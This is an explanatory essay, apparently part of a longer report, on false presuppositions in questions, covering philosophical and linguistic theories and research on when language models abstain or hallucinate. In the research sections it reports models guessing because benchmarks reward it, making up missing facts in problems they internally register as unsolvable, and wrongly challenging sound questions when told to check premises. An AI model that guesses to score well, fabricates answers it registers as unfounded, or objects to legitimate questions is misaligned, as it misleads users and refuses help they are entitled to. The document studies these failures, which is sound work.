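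The arithmetic of guessing is hard to dispute, but how much of models' guessing it explains is less certain, because a survey of benchmarks shows how tests score replies, not how companies train their models. The formal proof that guessing is best also assumes that every question has at least one reply, other than abstaining, that the grader will mark as right. Question (a) breaks this assumption if only dates can earn a point, since guessing and declining then both score zero. But a model trained mostly on questions that do have answers would still learn to guess, and the scoring would not discourage it from guessing on (a).

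Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. (The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

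Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" increased average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it decreased it by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. A high rate of "I don't know" is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against how bad a mistake would be.

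### Have the tests changed?

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than for a reply containing factual errors. The 2026 paper notes that, in a recent change, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score", which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer.

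Some benchmarks now report errors separately. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in the November update of AA-Omniscience, Google's then-unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The accuracy condition matters because a model that always declined would never hallucinate.

But these measures supplement the old ones, which mostly work as before. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still give no reward for abstaining.

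### What "I don't know" leaves out

Suppose all of this works, and a system has an accurate confidence for every direct answer. It answers "I don't know" to (a) because its confidence in every date is below the threshold. It gives the same answer to (c), about the number of letters Curie wrote in 1903, because its confidence in every number is also below the threshold.

Confidence is low for (a) because the system is almost sure that there was no third prize, and for (c) because it is sure that a correct number exists but has little idea which. A single confidence for each answer combines doubt about the presupposition with doubt about the details, so a person told "I don't know" can't tell which doubt is responsible. After this response, which Kaplan would have called stonewalling, someone who asked (a) will still believe in the third prize and may look for the date elsewhere.

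Selective prediction allows a system to consider replies other than direct answers. The system would assign very high confidence to "She won only two" and could give that reply instead of declining. But it has to generate the reply first, and a system that generates only dates and checks each one never will. The scoring would also have to change. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. If a test counts a correction as a form of abstention, as AbstentionBench does, "She won only two" scores no higher than "I don't know", and training on that score doesn't favor the more helpful reply.

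## Does a false presupposition leave a question without an answer?

France has no king. A respondent can truthfully answer "no" to "Is the king of France bald?" if the statement "The king of France is bald" is false, but not if it is neither true nor false. Philosophers still disagree about which it is, and linguists have a similar disagreement about whether "nobody" answers "Who came?"

### Russell and Strawson

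In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell held that the statement about the king is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his analysis treats a sentence of this kind as making three claims, in this case: there is at least one king of France, there is at most one, and whoever is king of France is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole statement is false.

For Russell, "The king of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean "It is not the case that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald", which is true, or "There is exactly one king of France, and he is not bald", which is false. So "no" is a true answer to "Is the king of France bald?" on the first reading but a false one on the second.

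P. F. Strawson replied to Russell in *On Referring* (1950) that somebody who says today that the king of France is bald says nothing true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he thought Russell's main support was the fact that the sentence has a meaning even though there is no king. Strawson agreed that the sentence has a meaning, but held that only particular uses of it can refer to someone or be true or false. Somebody who used it in 1700 would have made a claim about Louis XIV, but a speaker today fails to refer to anyone, so the issue of truth doesn't arise. The same goes for "The king of France is not bald", so the yes-or-no question "Is the king of France bald?" has no true answer.

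The two views also differ on "Did Curie win her third Nobel Prize in 1921?" Russell's analysis makes "no" a true answer, at least on one reading. On Strawson's analysis, the respondent can only correct the question. Both views make "no" a true answer to question (b), "Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize?", because it asks whether there was a third prize without referring to one.

Stalnaker suggested a position between the two. As Abrusán and Szendrői (2013) describe it in *Experimenting with the king of France*, "The king of France is bald" entails that there is a king and also requires the speakers to take his existence for granted. If there is no king, the statement is false, as Russell said, but also inappropriate to say. Answering "No" to "Is the king of France bald?" would then be true but would not mention that there is no king.

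Others keep Strawson's distinction but give statements with a failed presupposition their own truth value. Seuren, in *Presupposition, negation and trivalence*, calls a statement "minimally false" if its presuppositions hold but what it asserts is wrong, and "radically false" if a presupposition fails. He also distinguishes the usual "not", which keeps the presupposition, from a use that rejects it, as in "The king of France isn't bald – there is no king of France."

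Seuren points out that Russell's analysis of "the" doesn't extend to other triggers, such as "stop". If "I have stopped smoking" meant "I smoked before, and I don't smoke now", then "Alice hopes that I have stopped smoking" would mean that Alice hopes I used to smoke, which it doesn't. This is a good reason not to treat a presupposition as just another claim in the sentence. It doesn't show that the sentence lacks a truth value when the presupposition is false, since Stalnaker's position also allows us to treat the two parts differently.

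### What the sentence is about

Strawson later accepted that some statements that mention the nonexistent king of France seem false. His example in *Identifying Reference and Truth-Values* (1964) was "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France." He explained this by the sentence's *topic*, meaning what it is about. This sentence is about the exhibition and mentions the king only to describe it. "The king of France is bald" is normally about the king, so there is nothing for it to be true or false of. But if somebody has just asked for examples of famous bald people, the topic is bald celebrities, and the same sentence seems false.

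Von Fintel offered a different explanation in 2004. He argued that people may reject a sentence as false even when it is neither true nor false, as long as they could check it against something other than the king. "The king of France is on a state visit to Australia this week" seems false because one could, in principle, look at who is visiting Australia. "The king of France died in the car accident" also seems false, but "The king of France has heard about the car accident" doesn't, because examining the accident would show who died in it but not who has heard about it.

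If von Fintel is right, a bare "no" will seem more natural in reply to some false-presupposition questions than others. Someone asked whether Curie won her third Nobel Prize in 1921 can check that year's laureates, find that she isn't among them, and say "no" without noticing that she never won a third. "Was Curie's third Nobel Prize well deserved?" has the same false presupposition, but a list of laureates can't answer it, and "no" would sound like a criticism of the committee.

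### Who came?

Suppose that only two people, Ann and Bill, could have come to a party. There are four possible situations, and two standard theories give different answers to "Who came?":

| Situation | True answers in Hamblin's set | Complete answer in the partition |
|---|---|---|
| Both came | "Ann came", "Bill came" | "Ann and Bill came" |
| Only Ann came | "Ann came" | "Only Ann came" |
| Only Bill came | "Bill came" | "Only Bill came" |
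| Neither came | None | "Nobody came" |

In 1973 Charles Hamblin identified a question with the set of its possible answers. In the simplest version, the possible answers to "Who came?" are "Ann came" and "Bill came". If neither person came, both answers are false. By Belnap's definition, the question therefore presupposes that somebody came, and "nobody came" is a correction. Groenendijk and Stokhof's handbook chapter *Questions* attributes the same presupposition to Hintikka's theory, which paraphrases the question as a request to bring it about that the speaker knows who came.

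Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's 1984 theory counts only complete answers, which settle for each person whether they came to the party. These answers divide all the possibilities into non-overlapping groups, called a *partition*. One group covers the case where nobody came, so "nobody came" is as good an answer as any other, and the question doesn't presuppose that anybody came.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hamblin gave no clear criterion for what counts as a possible answer. For example, his set of possible answers to "Who is coming for dinner?" includes "Paul is coming" but not "Only Paul and Nina are coming". Without a clear criterion, it is hard to use the absence of "nobody" from the set as evidence that "nobody" isn't an answer.

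The partition theory has a clearer criterion, since people usually know what a complete true answer would be. But it does not easily distinguish an answer from a reply that merely disposes of the question. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", the reply "Ann isn't coming" removes the issue without resolving it as the questioner intended, much as "She won only two" does for (a). Likewise, when someone asks "Is Ann coming, or Bill?" and expects one name, a simple partition treats "Ann", "Bill", "neither" and "both" alike, although the last two don't fit that expectation.

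Even if "nobody" answers "Who came?", it doesn't follow that "never" answers (a), "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" This question has two possible sources of presupposition, the word "when" and the phrase "her third Nobel Prize", and the partition theory deals only with the first. If Russell is right about the phrase, "Curie won her third Nobel Prize in 1921" is false, and so is the corresponding statement for every other year, so "never" is a complete and true answer on the partition theory. If Strawson is right, those statements are neither true nor false, so the actual situation doesn't belong to any group in the partition and (a) has no true answer. On Hamblin's theory, (a) has no true answer under either analysis, because his set of possible answers contains only dates.

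### Which student came?

"Which student came?" seems to assume that exactly one did. Veneeta Dayal explained this in her 1996 book *Locality in WH Quantification* by requiring the set of possible answers to contain a strongest true answer, meaning a true answer that entails all the other true ones.

Suppose that Ann and Bill are the only students. Because "student" is singular, the possible answers are "Ann came" and "Bill came". The requirement works out as follows:

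- If only Ann came, "Ann came" is the only true answer, so it is the strongest. The same goes for Bill.
- If neither came, no answer is true, so none is strongest.
- If both came, both answers are true, but neither entails the other. Again there is no strongest true answer.

The question therefore fails in two of the four situations. The plural "Which students came?" also allows the answer "Ann and Bill came". When both came, this answer is true and entails the other two, so the plural question fails only when neither came.

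The singular question is a problem for the simple test of whether a question has a true answer. When both students came, "Ann came" is true, so the question passes the test, but someone who hears only that answer will conclude that Bill didn't come. Belnap's approach can give the same result as Dayal's by including "only" in the direct answers, as with Jones's homes in Spain and Germany.

A variant of question (d) has this fault. "In which year did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize?" has two true answers, 1903 and 1911, and neither entails the other.

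### Presuppositions in inquisitive semantics

*Inquisitive semantics*, a more recent theory, starts from the information that would settle a question. Ciardelli's *Inquisitive Logic* shows how the theory treats presuppositions, using the roll of a die and the question "Which even number is the outcome?" Three pieces of information settle it: that the outcome is two, that it is four, and that it is six. Each implies that the outcome is even, which is what the question presupposes.

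In general, a piece of information corresponds to the set of situations it leaves open. A question's presupposition combines the sets for every piece of information that settles the question. If the die shows three, that situation is in none of the sets, so the presupposition is false. Ciardelli adopts Belnap's suggestion of calling a question "true" in the situations where something true would settle it, but notes that this is a technical use of the word.

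But the theory doesn't determine whether "nobody came" is an answer. If only information about somebody who came can settle "Who came?", then the combined set contains the first three situations in the party example, and the question presupposes that somebody came. If the information that nobody came also settles it, the set contains all four, and the question doesn't presuppose that. The basic version of inquisitive semantics requires every question to cover all the possibilities, so the answers to "Who came?" have to include "nobody" or something like it. Ciardelli's die example drops that requirement. Both choices are consistent with the idea of settling a question, so we have to choose between them using evidence about how people use the words.

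### Asking about the presupposition first

A questioner can avoid the problem by asking "Did Curie win a third Nobel Prize, and if so, when?" The second part asks for the date of a third prize, but the question as a whole doesn't assume she won one, so "no" answers it completely.

Enguehard, in *Explaining presupposition projection in (coordinations of) polar questions*, studies this effect in joined yes-or-no questions about an imaginary country, Syldavia. "Is the Syldavian monarch a progressive?" presupposes that Syldavia has a monarch. But what comes before it can remove the presupposition:

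| Question | Does it presuppose a monarchy? |
|---|---|
| Is Syldavia a monarchy, and is the Syldavian monarch a progressive? | No |
| Is Syldavia a republic, or is the Syldavian monarch a progressive? | No |
| Is Syldavia rich in mineral resources, and is the Syldavian monarch a progressive? | Yes |

The order of joined questions matters. "Is the Syldavian monarch a progressive, and is Syldavia a monarchy?" sounds wrong because the first question presupposes a yes to the second. Order matters for statements too. "Syldavia is a monarchy and the Syldavian monarch is a progressive" is fine, but reversing it makes the second half pointless.

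The first question also has to mention the right alternative. "Is Syldavia a republic, and is the Syldavian monarch a progressive?" sounds wrong, and so does the version that begins "Is Syldavia a monarchy or not, and…" Yet if every country is either a monarchy or a republic, the same information answers "Is Syldavia a monarchy?", "Is Syldavia a republic?" and "Is Syldavia a monarchy or not?" Hamblin's theory, the partition theory and basic inquisitive semantics therefore can't distinguish them in this context. Enguehard concludes that a theory must treat the "yes" and "no" answers to a yes-or-no question differently, so that the second question can rely on a "yes" to the first. He extends inquisitive semantics with a third truth value to allow for this.

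These are judgements about carefully constructed English examples, but they have a practical use. A program that examined each clause separately would find "her third prize" in "Did Curie win a third Nobel Prize, and was her third prize for medicine?" and might wrongly report a mistake by the questioner. To avoid this, the program needs to check whether the presupposition is already in question in an earlier clause.

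### What speakers say about the king of France

Abrusán and Szendrői tested Strawson's and von Fintel's ideas on 33 native English speakers, one of whom didn't finish. Participants, who thought they were taking a trivia quiz, read statements and clicked "true", "false" or "can't say". Eight descriptions of things that don't exist, such as "the Pope's wife" and "the volcanoes of Kent", appeared in 11 types of sentence. These sentences were mixed with almost twice as many ordinary statements. One type, such as "France has a king and he is bald", asserted outright that the thing existed, to check that participants knew it didn't.

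The table gives an example of each main type, with average results for all eight descriptions:

| Example | True | Can't say | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king of France is bald. | 3.1% | 19.1% | 77.8% |
| The king of France isn't bald. | 21.3% | 33.9% | 44.9% |
| The king of France is not on a state visit to Australia this week. | 45.6% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| The king of France is not married to Carla Bruni. | 71.8% | 9.7% | 18.5% |
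| The king of France, he wasn't invited to have dinner with Sarkozy. | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Sarkozy, he wasn't invited to have dinner with the king of France. | 64.9% | 19.5% | 15.7% |

The first row seems to support Russell. The other positive sentences gave similar results, with no significant differences between types. But if people simply treated the first sentence as false, one might expect them to call its negation true, and only about a fifth of the responses to the negation were "true".

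Responses to the negative sentences did differ, largely as von Fintel and Strawson would expect. People were more likely to say "true" when the sentence mentioned something they could check, such as Australia, and even more likely when they already knew the relevant fact, such as that Bruni was married to Nicolas Sarkozy, then the French president. They also said "true" more often when Sarkozy came first, as the topic, than when the king did.

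Abrusán and Szendrői show that all three theories can accommodate these results with some additions. A follower of Russell can say that people were unsure which reading of "not" to choose, and that having something to check pushed them towards the true reading. But this doesn't easily explain why people said "true" more often when the king was the topic of a sentence that mentioned Sarkozy than in "The king of France isn't bald". A follower of Strawson can say that people clicked "false" to reject a sentence, without meaning that it was strictly false. On Stalnaker's view, "The king of France isn't bald" is true, but people hesitate to say so because that would seem to accept that there is a king. Abrusán and Szendrői find this explanation the most straightforward. In an earlier version of their paper, they favoured a theory with only two truth values.

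The averages also hide differences between people. Four participants behaved much as Russell would predict, calling the basic positive sentences false 97% of the time and their negations true 84% of the time. Seven others chose "can't say" for at least three of the eight basic positive sentences. English speakers may not all treat such sentences the same way.

Thalmann (2025), in *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, criticises the quiz for telling people that there were no right or wrong answers, and for including no sentences that would reliably show what a truth-value gap looks like in people's responses. In Thalmann's two experiments, each with 24 participants, people rated German sentences about pictures of shapes, such as "The triangle is to the left of the square". The sliding scale ran from "completely false" to "completely true", with "neither" in the middle. For comparison, participants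 also rated sentences such as "The triangles are to the left of the square" when only some of the triangles were. Earlier research had found that people judge such sentences neither true nor false.

If the picture contained no triangle, people rated the sentence false. If it contained more than one of a shape that the sentence referred to with "the", ratings fell in the middle, like those for the comparison sentences. Changing the word order to alter the topic made no difference. The results therefore fit Russell's theory well when the thing described didn't exist, but fit Strawson's better when there was more than one. Thalmann notes that this broadly fits a 2015 proposal by Elizabeth Coppock and David Beaver that "the" presupposes there is at most one such thing, but not that one exists.

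Von Fintel could reply that the pictures gave people something to check, since people could look to the left of the square and see no triangle there. Thalmann expected judgements reached in this indirect way to vary more, but in the second experiment the ratings for sentences about missing shapes varied less than those for any other main type of sentence. This is some evidence that people simply found these sentences false.

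If the result carries over to questions, a question that presupposes a prize Curie never won may need different treatment from one that presupposes she won only one. "No" would be a true answer to "Did Curie win her third Nobel Prize in 1921?" But neither "yes" nor "no" would be a satisfactory answer to "Was Curie's Nobel Prize for chemistry?", because she won two and only one was for chemistry.

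### The same words as an answer or a correction

For "Who came?", the dispute has little effect on what the respondent should say. "Nobody came" is an answer on the partition theory and a correction on Hamblin's, but the questioner learns the same thing either way. The dispute matters more for scoring replies. A test that sorts replies into answers and corrections has to choose a theory, and it could mark a model down for answering a question it should have corrected, even though the reply was right.

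The theories can lead to different replies to yes-or-no questions. Russell's analysis allows a bare "no" to "Did Curie win her third Nobel Prize in 1921?", but Strawson's does not. "No, she won only two" is acceptable on every theory and doesn't suggest that she won a third prize in some other year.

Experiments on statements can't fully settle the dispute, because people may use "false" for anything they want to reject. Testing questions together with their replies would help. Participants could be told that nobody came, read "Who came?" followed by "Nobody", and judge whether the second speaker answered the question or objected to it. Treating "Nobody" like "Ann" would support the partition theory, while treating it like "She won only two" as a reply to (a) would support Hamblin's. Reports of knowledge offer another test, because if "nobody came" is a complete answer, somebody who knows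 that nobody came should count as knowing who came.

For yes-or-no questions, participants would need to judge separately whether "no" was true and whether it was misleading. Russell and Stalnaker can both accept that it is true and misleading, while Strawson has to deny that it is true. Showing that people object to the assumption would not decide between the three theories. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues found that ordinary speakers count some questions as lies when the asker deliberately conveys a presupposition they believe to be false. People evidently hold askers responsible for what their questions take for granted, but all three theories can accept that.

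The tests would also have to cover presupposition triggers other than "the". *Experimental investigations of the typology of presupposition triggers* (Cummins, Amaral and Katsos, 2012), a pilot study, found signs that triggers push information into the background to different degrees. "No" might therefore be a true answer to a question about the king of France but not to "Have you stopped smoking?" when the person asking wrongly thinks you used to smoke.

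## Does low confidence reveal a false presupposition?

A model that is confident Marie Curie won only two Nobel Prizes should have little confidence in any date for a third. The rules of probability require this, but language models' confidence may not follow those rules. Benedikt Wagner tested the idea in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. On questions people had asked online, the models' confidence was almost useless for finding false presuppositions. Their internal activations were a better guide, but only a moderately good one.

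### Three classes of question

Wagner sorts the questions put to each model into three classes:

- answerable questions that the model answers rightly
- answerable questions that the model answers wrongly
- unanswerable questions, which the model should not try to answer

"When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" is in the first class if the model outputs 1911 and in the second if it outputs 1921. Question (a), about her third prize, is in the third class whatever the model outputs.

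Wagner measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer, and compared it with what a *probe* could find. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total might mean "answerable". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to working out from a brain scan what information the brain represents. Wagner's probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

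The results are in *AUROC*, the measure used earlier for P(IK). For answerability, AUROC is how often an answerable question gets a higher score than an unanswerable one, so random scoring would give about 0.5.

### Results on SelfAware

The first set of questions came from SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions are mostly philosophical, subjective or scientifically unsettled. To keep the comparison fair, Wagner trained the same kind of classifier on the confidence measures as on the activations. These are the ranges across the five models:

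| The classifier reads | Was the answer right? | Was the question answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was right but a poor guide to whether the question had one. The average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations, show why:

| | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
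|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability score from the probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Gemma was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones it got wrong. The probe instead grouped all the answerable questions together, whether Gemma got them right or wrong. Its training labels had grouped them this way too, but when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of training, the probe still placed them much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones.

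The low figures for confidence also depend on the models' accuracy, which was only 28% to 42% on the answerable questions. For a single confidence score, the AUROC for answerability averages how often right answers get higher confidence than unanswerable questions and how often wrong answers do, weighted by the shares of right and wrong answers. Suppose the rate is 75% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. A model that is right on 28% of answerable questions then scores 0.57, while one that is right on 90% scores about 0.73. The more accurate model looks better at detecting unanswerable questions, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish them from answerable questions it gets wrong.

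### How much the wording gives away

The probe's near-perfect scores on SelfAware are less impressive than they look. Wagner trained another classifier on only the words in each question, without a language model, and it predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.87. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so a probe can do well by recognising that a question sounds philosophical.

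Asking the models directly whether they could answer also worked for some of them. This measure, P(IK), scored 0.88 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 with the three Qwen models.

Wagner tested Gemma's probe on ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries to see whether it had learned anything beyond vocabulary. The probe scored 0.76, so it had learned something more general, but the model's confidence scored 0.90. The questions about invented countries falsely presuppose that the country exists, and low confidence revealed this. Wagner's explanation is that the model is less confident about names it recognises as fictional. Question (a) contains no strange name, so there is less reason to expect low confidence.

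### Natural questions from Reddit

The *CREPE* benchmark is a better test because its sound and unsound questions both come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner gave each model 500 of each kind. The table shows how well each method detected the false presuppositions:

| Method | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Classifier trained on confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
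| P(True): asking whether the model's own answer is right | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK): asking whether it can answer the question | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question rests on a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means | 0.74–0.78 |

The *difference of means* is a simpler probe. It subtracts the average activations for one class from the average for the other, and scores each question by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

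Confidence was at or near chance for every model, and direct questioning reached 0.67 at best. Scores based on the models' activations did better than either, even though the wording of the questions now offered few clues. But even the best of these scores ranked a sound question above an unsound one only about three times in four. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since people can disagree about what a question presupposes.

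These results don't refute the argument from probability. When Qwen2.5 7B was asked whether questions rested on a false premise, the average probability it assigned to there being none was 93% for questions without a false premise and 84% for questions with one. If a model assigns such a high probability to a false presupposition, there is no reason to expect it to have low confidence in an answer that depends on it.

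Wagner's confidence measures use a single answer, so they don't include semantic entropy, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a related test of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, because models repeat popular misconceptions consistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged replies that already expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, so they are poorly suited to catching an error like "in 1921".

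### Telling a model to check the premises

In a further experiment, Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 sound and 120 unsound CREPE questions and told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without the instruction, the model never explicitly challenged a false presupposition. With it, the model challenged 74% of the unsound questions, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one objection, it wrongly claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the unsound questions and 78% of the sound ones.

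The instruction made the models more likely to object but no better at recognizing when they should. Larger models may have the same problem. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, a production model, also rejected many true presuppositions.

Wagner then let a probe decide which questions to check. The model got the instruction for the 35% of questions that the probe rated least answerable, and the ordinary prompt for the rest:

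| Which questions got the instruction | Llama: unsound / sound challenged | Qwen: unsound / sound challenged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

Checking fewer questions always reduces false challenges, so the comparison with random selection matters. The probe reduced them further than random selection did, while catching more real mistakes. Wagner says the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges, but that seems too high. On Llama's figures, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. If only a quarter of the questions were unsound, as in the full benchmark, that share would rise from about 30% to 50%, so half the challenges would still be mistaken.

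A justified challenge can also contain a wrong correction. A program compared Llama's explicit challenges to false presuppositions with the corrections in CREPE and found a match for only 53% of the challenges. The true figure may be higher because the program missed some paraphrases.

### A policy with two thresholds

Wagner also proposes answering a question only when the probe's answerability score and the confidence in the answer are both above a threshold. The policy may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong. Wagner set the thresholds on one group of SelfAware questions and used a second group to check, with 90% confidence, that the policy met both limits.

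A third group measured *coverage*, which here means the share of questions the model would answer rightly that the policy lets it answer. These groups were small, so the table gives counts for the two largest models:

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 5 of 16 | 7 of 17 (failed the check) |
| Answerability only | 7 of 16 | 6 of 17 |
| Two thresholds | 12 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
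| One score that combines both signals | 13 of 16 | 8 of 17 (failed the check) |

With Llama, two thresholds gave 75% coverage, compared with 31% for confidence alone. The combined score did better by one question. Wagner argues for separate thresholds because they let a developer state a limit for each kind of error. In the paper's results for the 14B model, the two-threshold policy and answerability alone both passed, although the paper says only the two-threshold policy did. The two-threshold policy failed with the three smaller models.

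Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions of the questions. For Llama, the policy passed in 68 of them, with an average coverage of 59%, so the 75% was somewhat lucky. For the three smaller models, it passed in only 18 to 32. When it passed, it almost always stayed within the limits on new questions.

These results are for SelfAware, where the wording of the questions made the probe's task easier. On CREPE, Wagner used only an answerability threshold and again allowed the model to answer at most 15% of unsound questions. Four of the five models met this limit, but they could answer only 9% to 25% of sound questions. Few people would use an assistant that declined at least three-quarters of sound questions.

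The policy declines to answer if either score is low, but the two scores could be used to choose different replies. A low answerability score could prompt the model to check the question for a mistake, as it should for (a). High answerability with low confidence would suggest replying "I don't know", which is the right reply to (c), the question about how many letters Curie wrote in 1903.

### Earlier work on answerability

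Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues had already shown in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) that a model's activations can indicate that a question is unanswerable even as the model makes up an answer. They gave three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters questions about a passage of text, some of which the passage didn't answer. The models usually answered anyway, but a probe trained on just 800 examples of their activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions well. The models also did much better when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable.

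*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. To test whether one model used the information their probe relied on, Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from the model's activations. The model became worse at recognising unanswerable questions, which suggests that it had been using that information.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used the difference of means to find a direction in the activations of two models, then added it while the models were reading. Adding it at full strength made the models decline about 97% of unanswerable questions, but also 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it made them answer most questions of both kinds. The direction clearly affects whether a model declines, though Lavi and colleagues had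 selected it partly for that effect.

Both studies concern information missing from a passage. A reader can't answer "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" from a passage that states only that Norman architecture came before it, but the question has no false presupposition. When Lavi and colleagues applied their directions to the false presuppositions in CREPE, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 59% to 62% even after they adjusted the threshold, compared with 76% to 96% on passages.

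Other researchers have had mixed results applying probes across types of question. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found that performance varied widely on unfamiliar data. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) found that probes transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, such as a missing fact in a maths problem. Probes trained on questions whose answers nobody knows transferred poorly to maths, although differences in wording may explain part of that. There may be no single "unanswerable" signal that covers both (a) and (c).

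Even a probe trained to detect false premises may not find the cause of a false answer. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. Removing the direction the probe used restored the right answer in none of the 25 cases where the model had suppressed it, while removing a direction associated with the false answer restored it in 11.

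### Answering problems that a model registers as unsolvable

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before replying, and researchers can sometimes see in those steps that a model has detected a problem. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems that had no solution, often because a condition was missing. These problems resemble false-presupposition questions, since asking for "the" value presupposes that the conditions determine one.

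The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the test problems. Otherwise they either made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space. One problem included an undefined operation, ⊗. A model noted that the problem might lack information, then considered whether the operation was associative and continued.

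Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone in circles, it answered "I don't know" at least once. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often did so correctly, but that request is leading because it presupposes that the problem is unanswerable. The researchers' probes are better evidence because their task was to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most did so with over 80% accuracy.

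They then used the activation probe to decide when to remind a model that it could decline. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised correct refusals from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell from 70% to 67%. Triggering the reminder when the model was confident in "I don't know" instead raised correct refusals to only 31%.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, compared how often two models noticed missing information with how often they declined to answer. The models' written reasoning identified missing information in 45% and 53% of cases, but they declined in only 19% and 21%. After being trained to judge whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it, they declined in over 99% of the cases where they noticed something missing. However, their accuracy on well-specified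 problems fell by about 4 to 5 percentage points.

So better detection will not always produce a better reply. The CREPE results point to the opposite problem, in which the signal itself is weak and training a model to act on it would not make up for that.

### A test for frontier models

Wagner doesn't claim that the pattern holds for much larger models, which may be better at judging their own questions. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) provides some evidence that they still have trouble. It tested whether models, including closed ones, could distinguish questions with no definite answer from questions beyond their ability. Larger closed models generally did better, but even the best struggled. The test relied on what the models wrote, so it can't show whether their confidence and activations carry different information.

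Repeating the CREPE experiment on a frontier model wouldn't settle the matter either. Such a model gets more sound questions right, which can raise the score for confidence without making it any better at recognising false presuppositions. The test should compare false-presupposition questions with sound questions *that the model gets wrong*. If confidence is equally low for both, the model can't use it to decide which reply to give.

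The wording of a question must not reveal whether its presupposition is true. "When did … win a second Nobel Prize?" is sound for Marie Curie and Linus Pauling but not for Albert Einstein. Researchers would need hundreds of questions like this, with each name and phrase appearing equally often in sound and unsound ones. Many of the sound questions would also need to be hard enough for a frontier model to get wrong.

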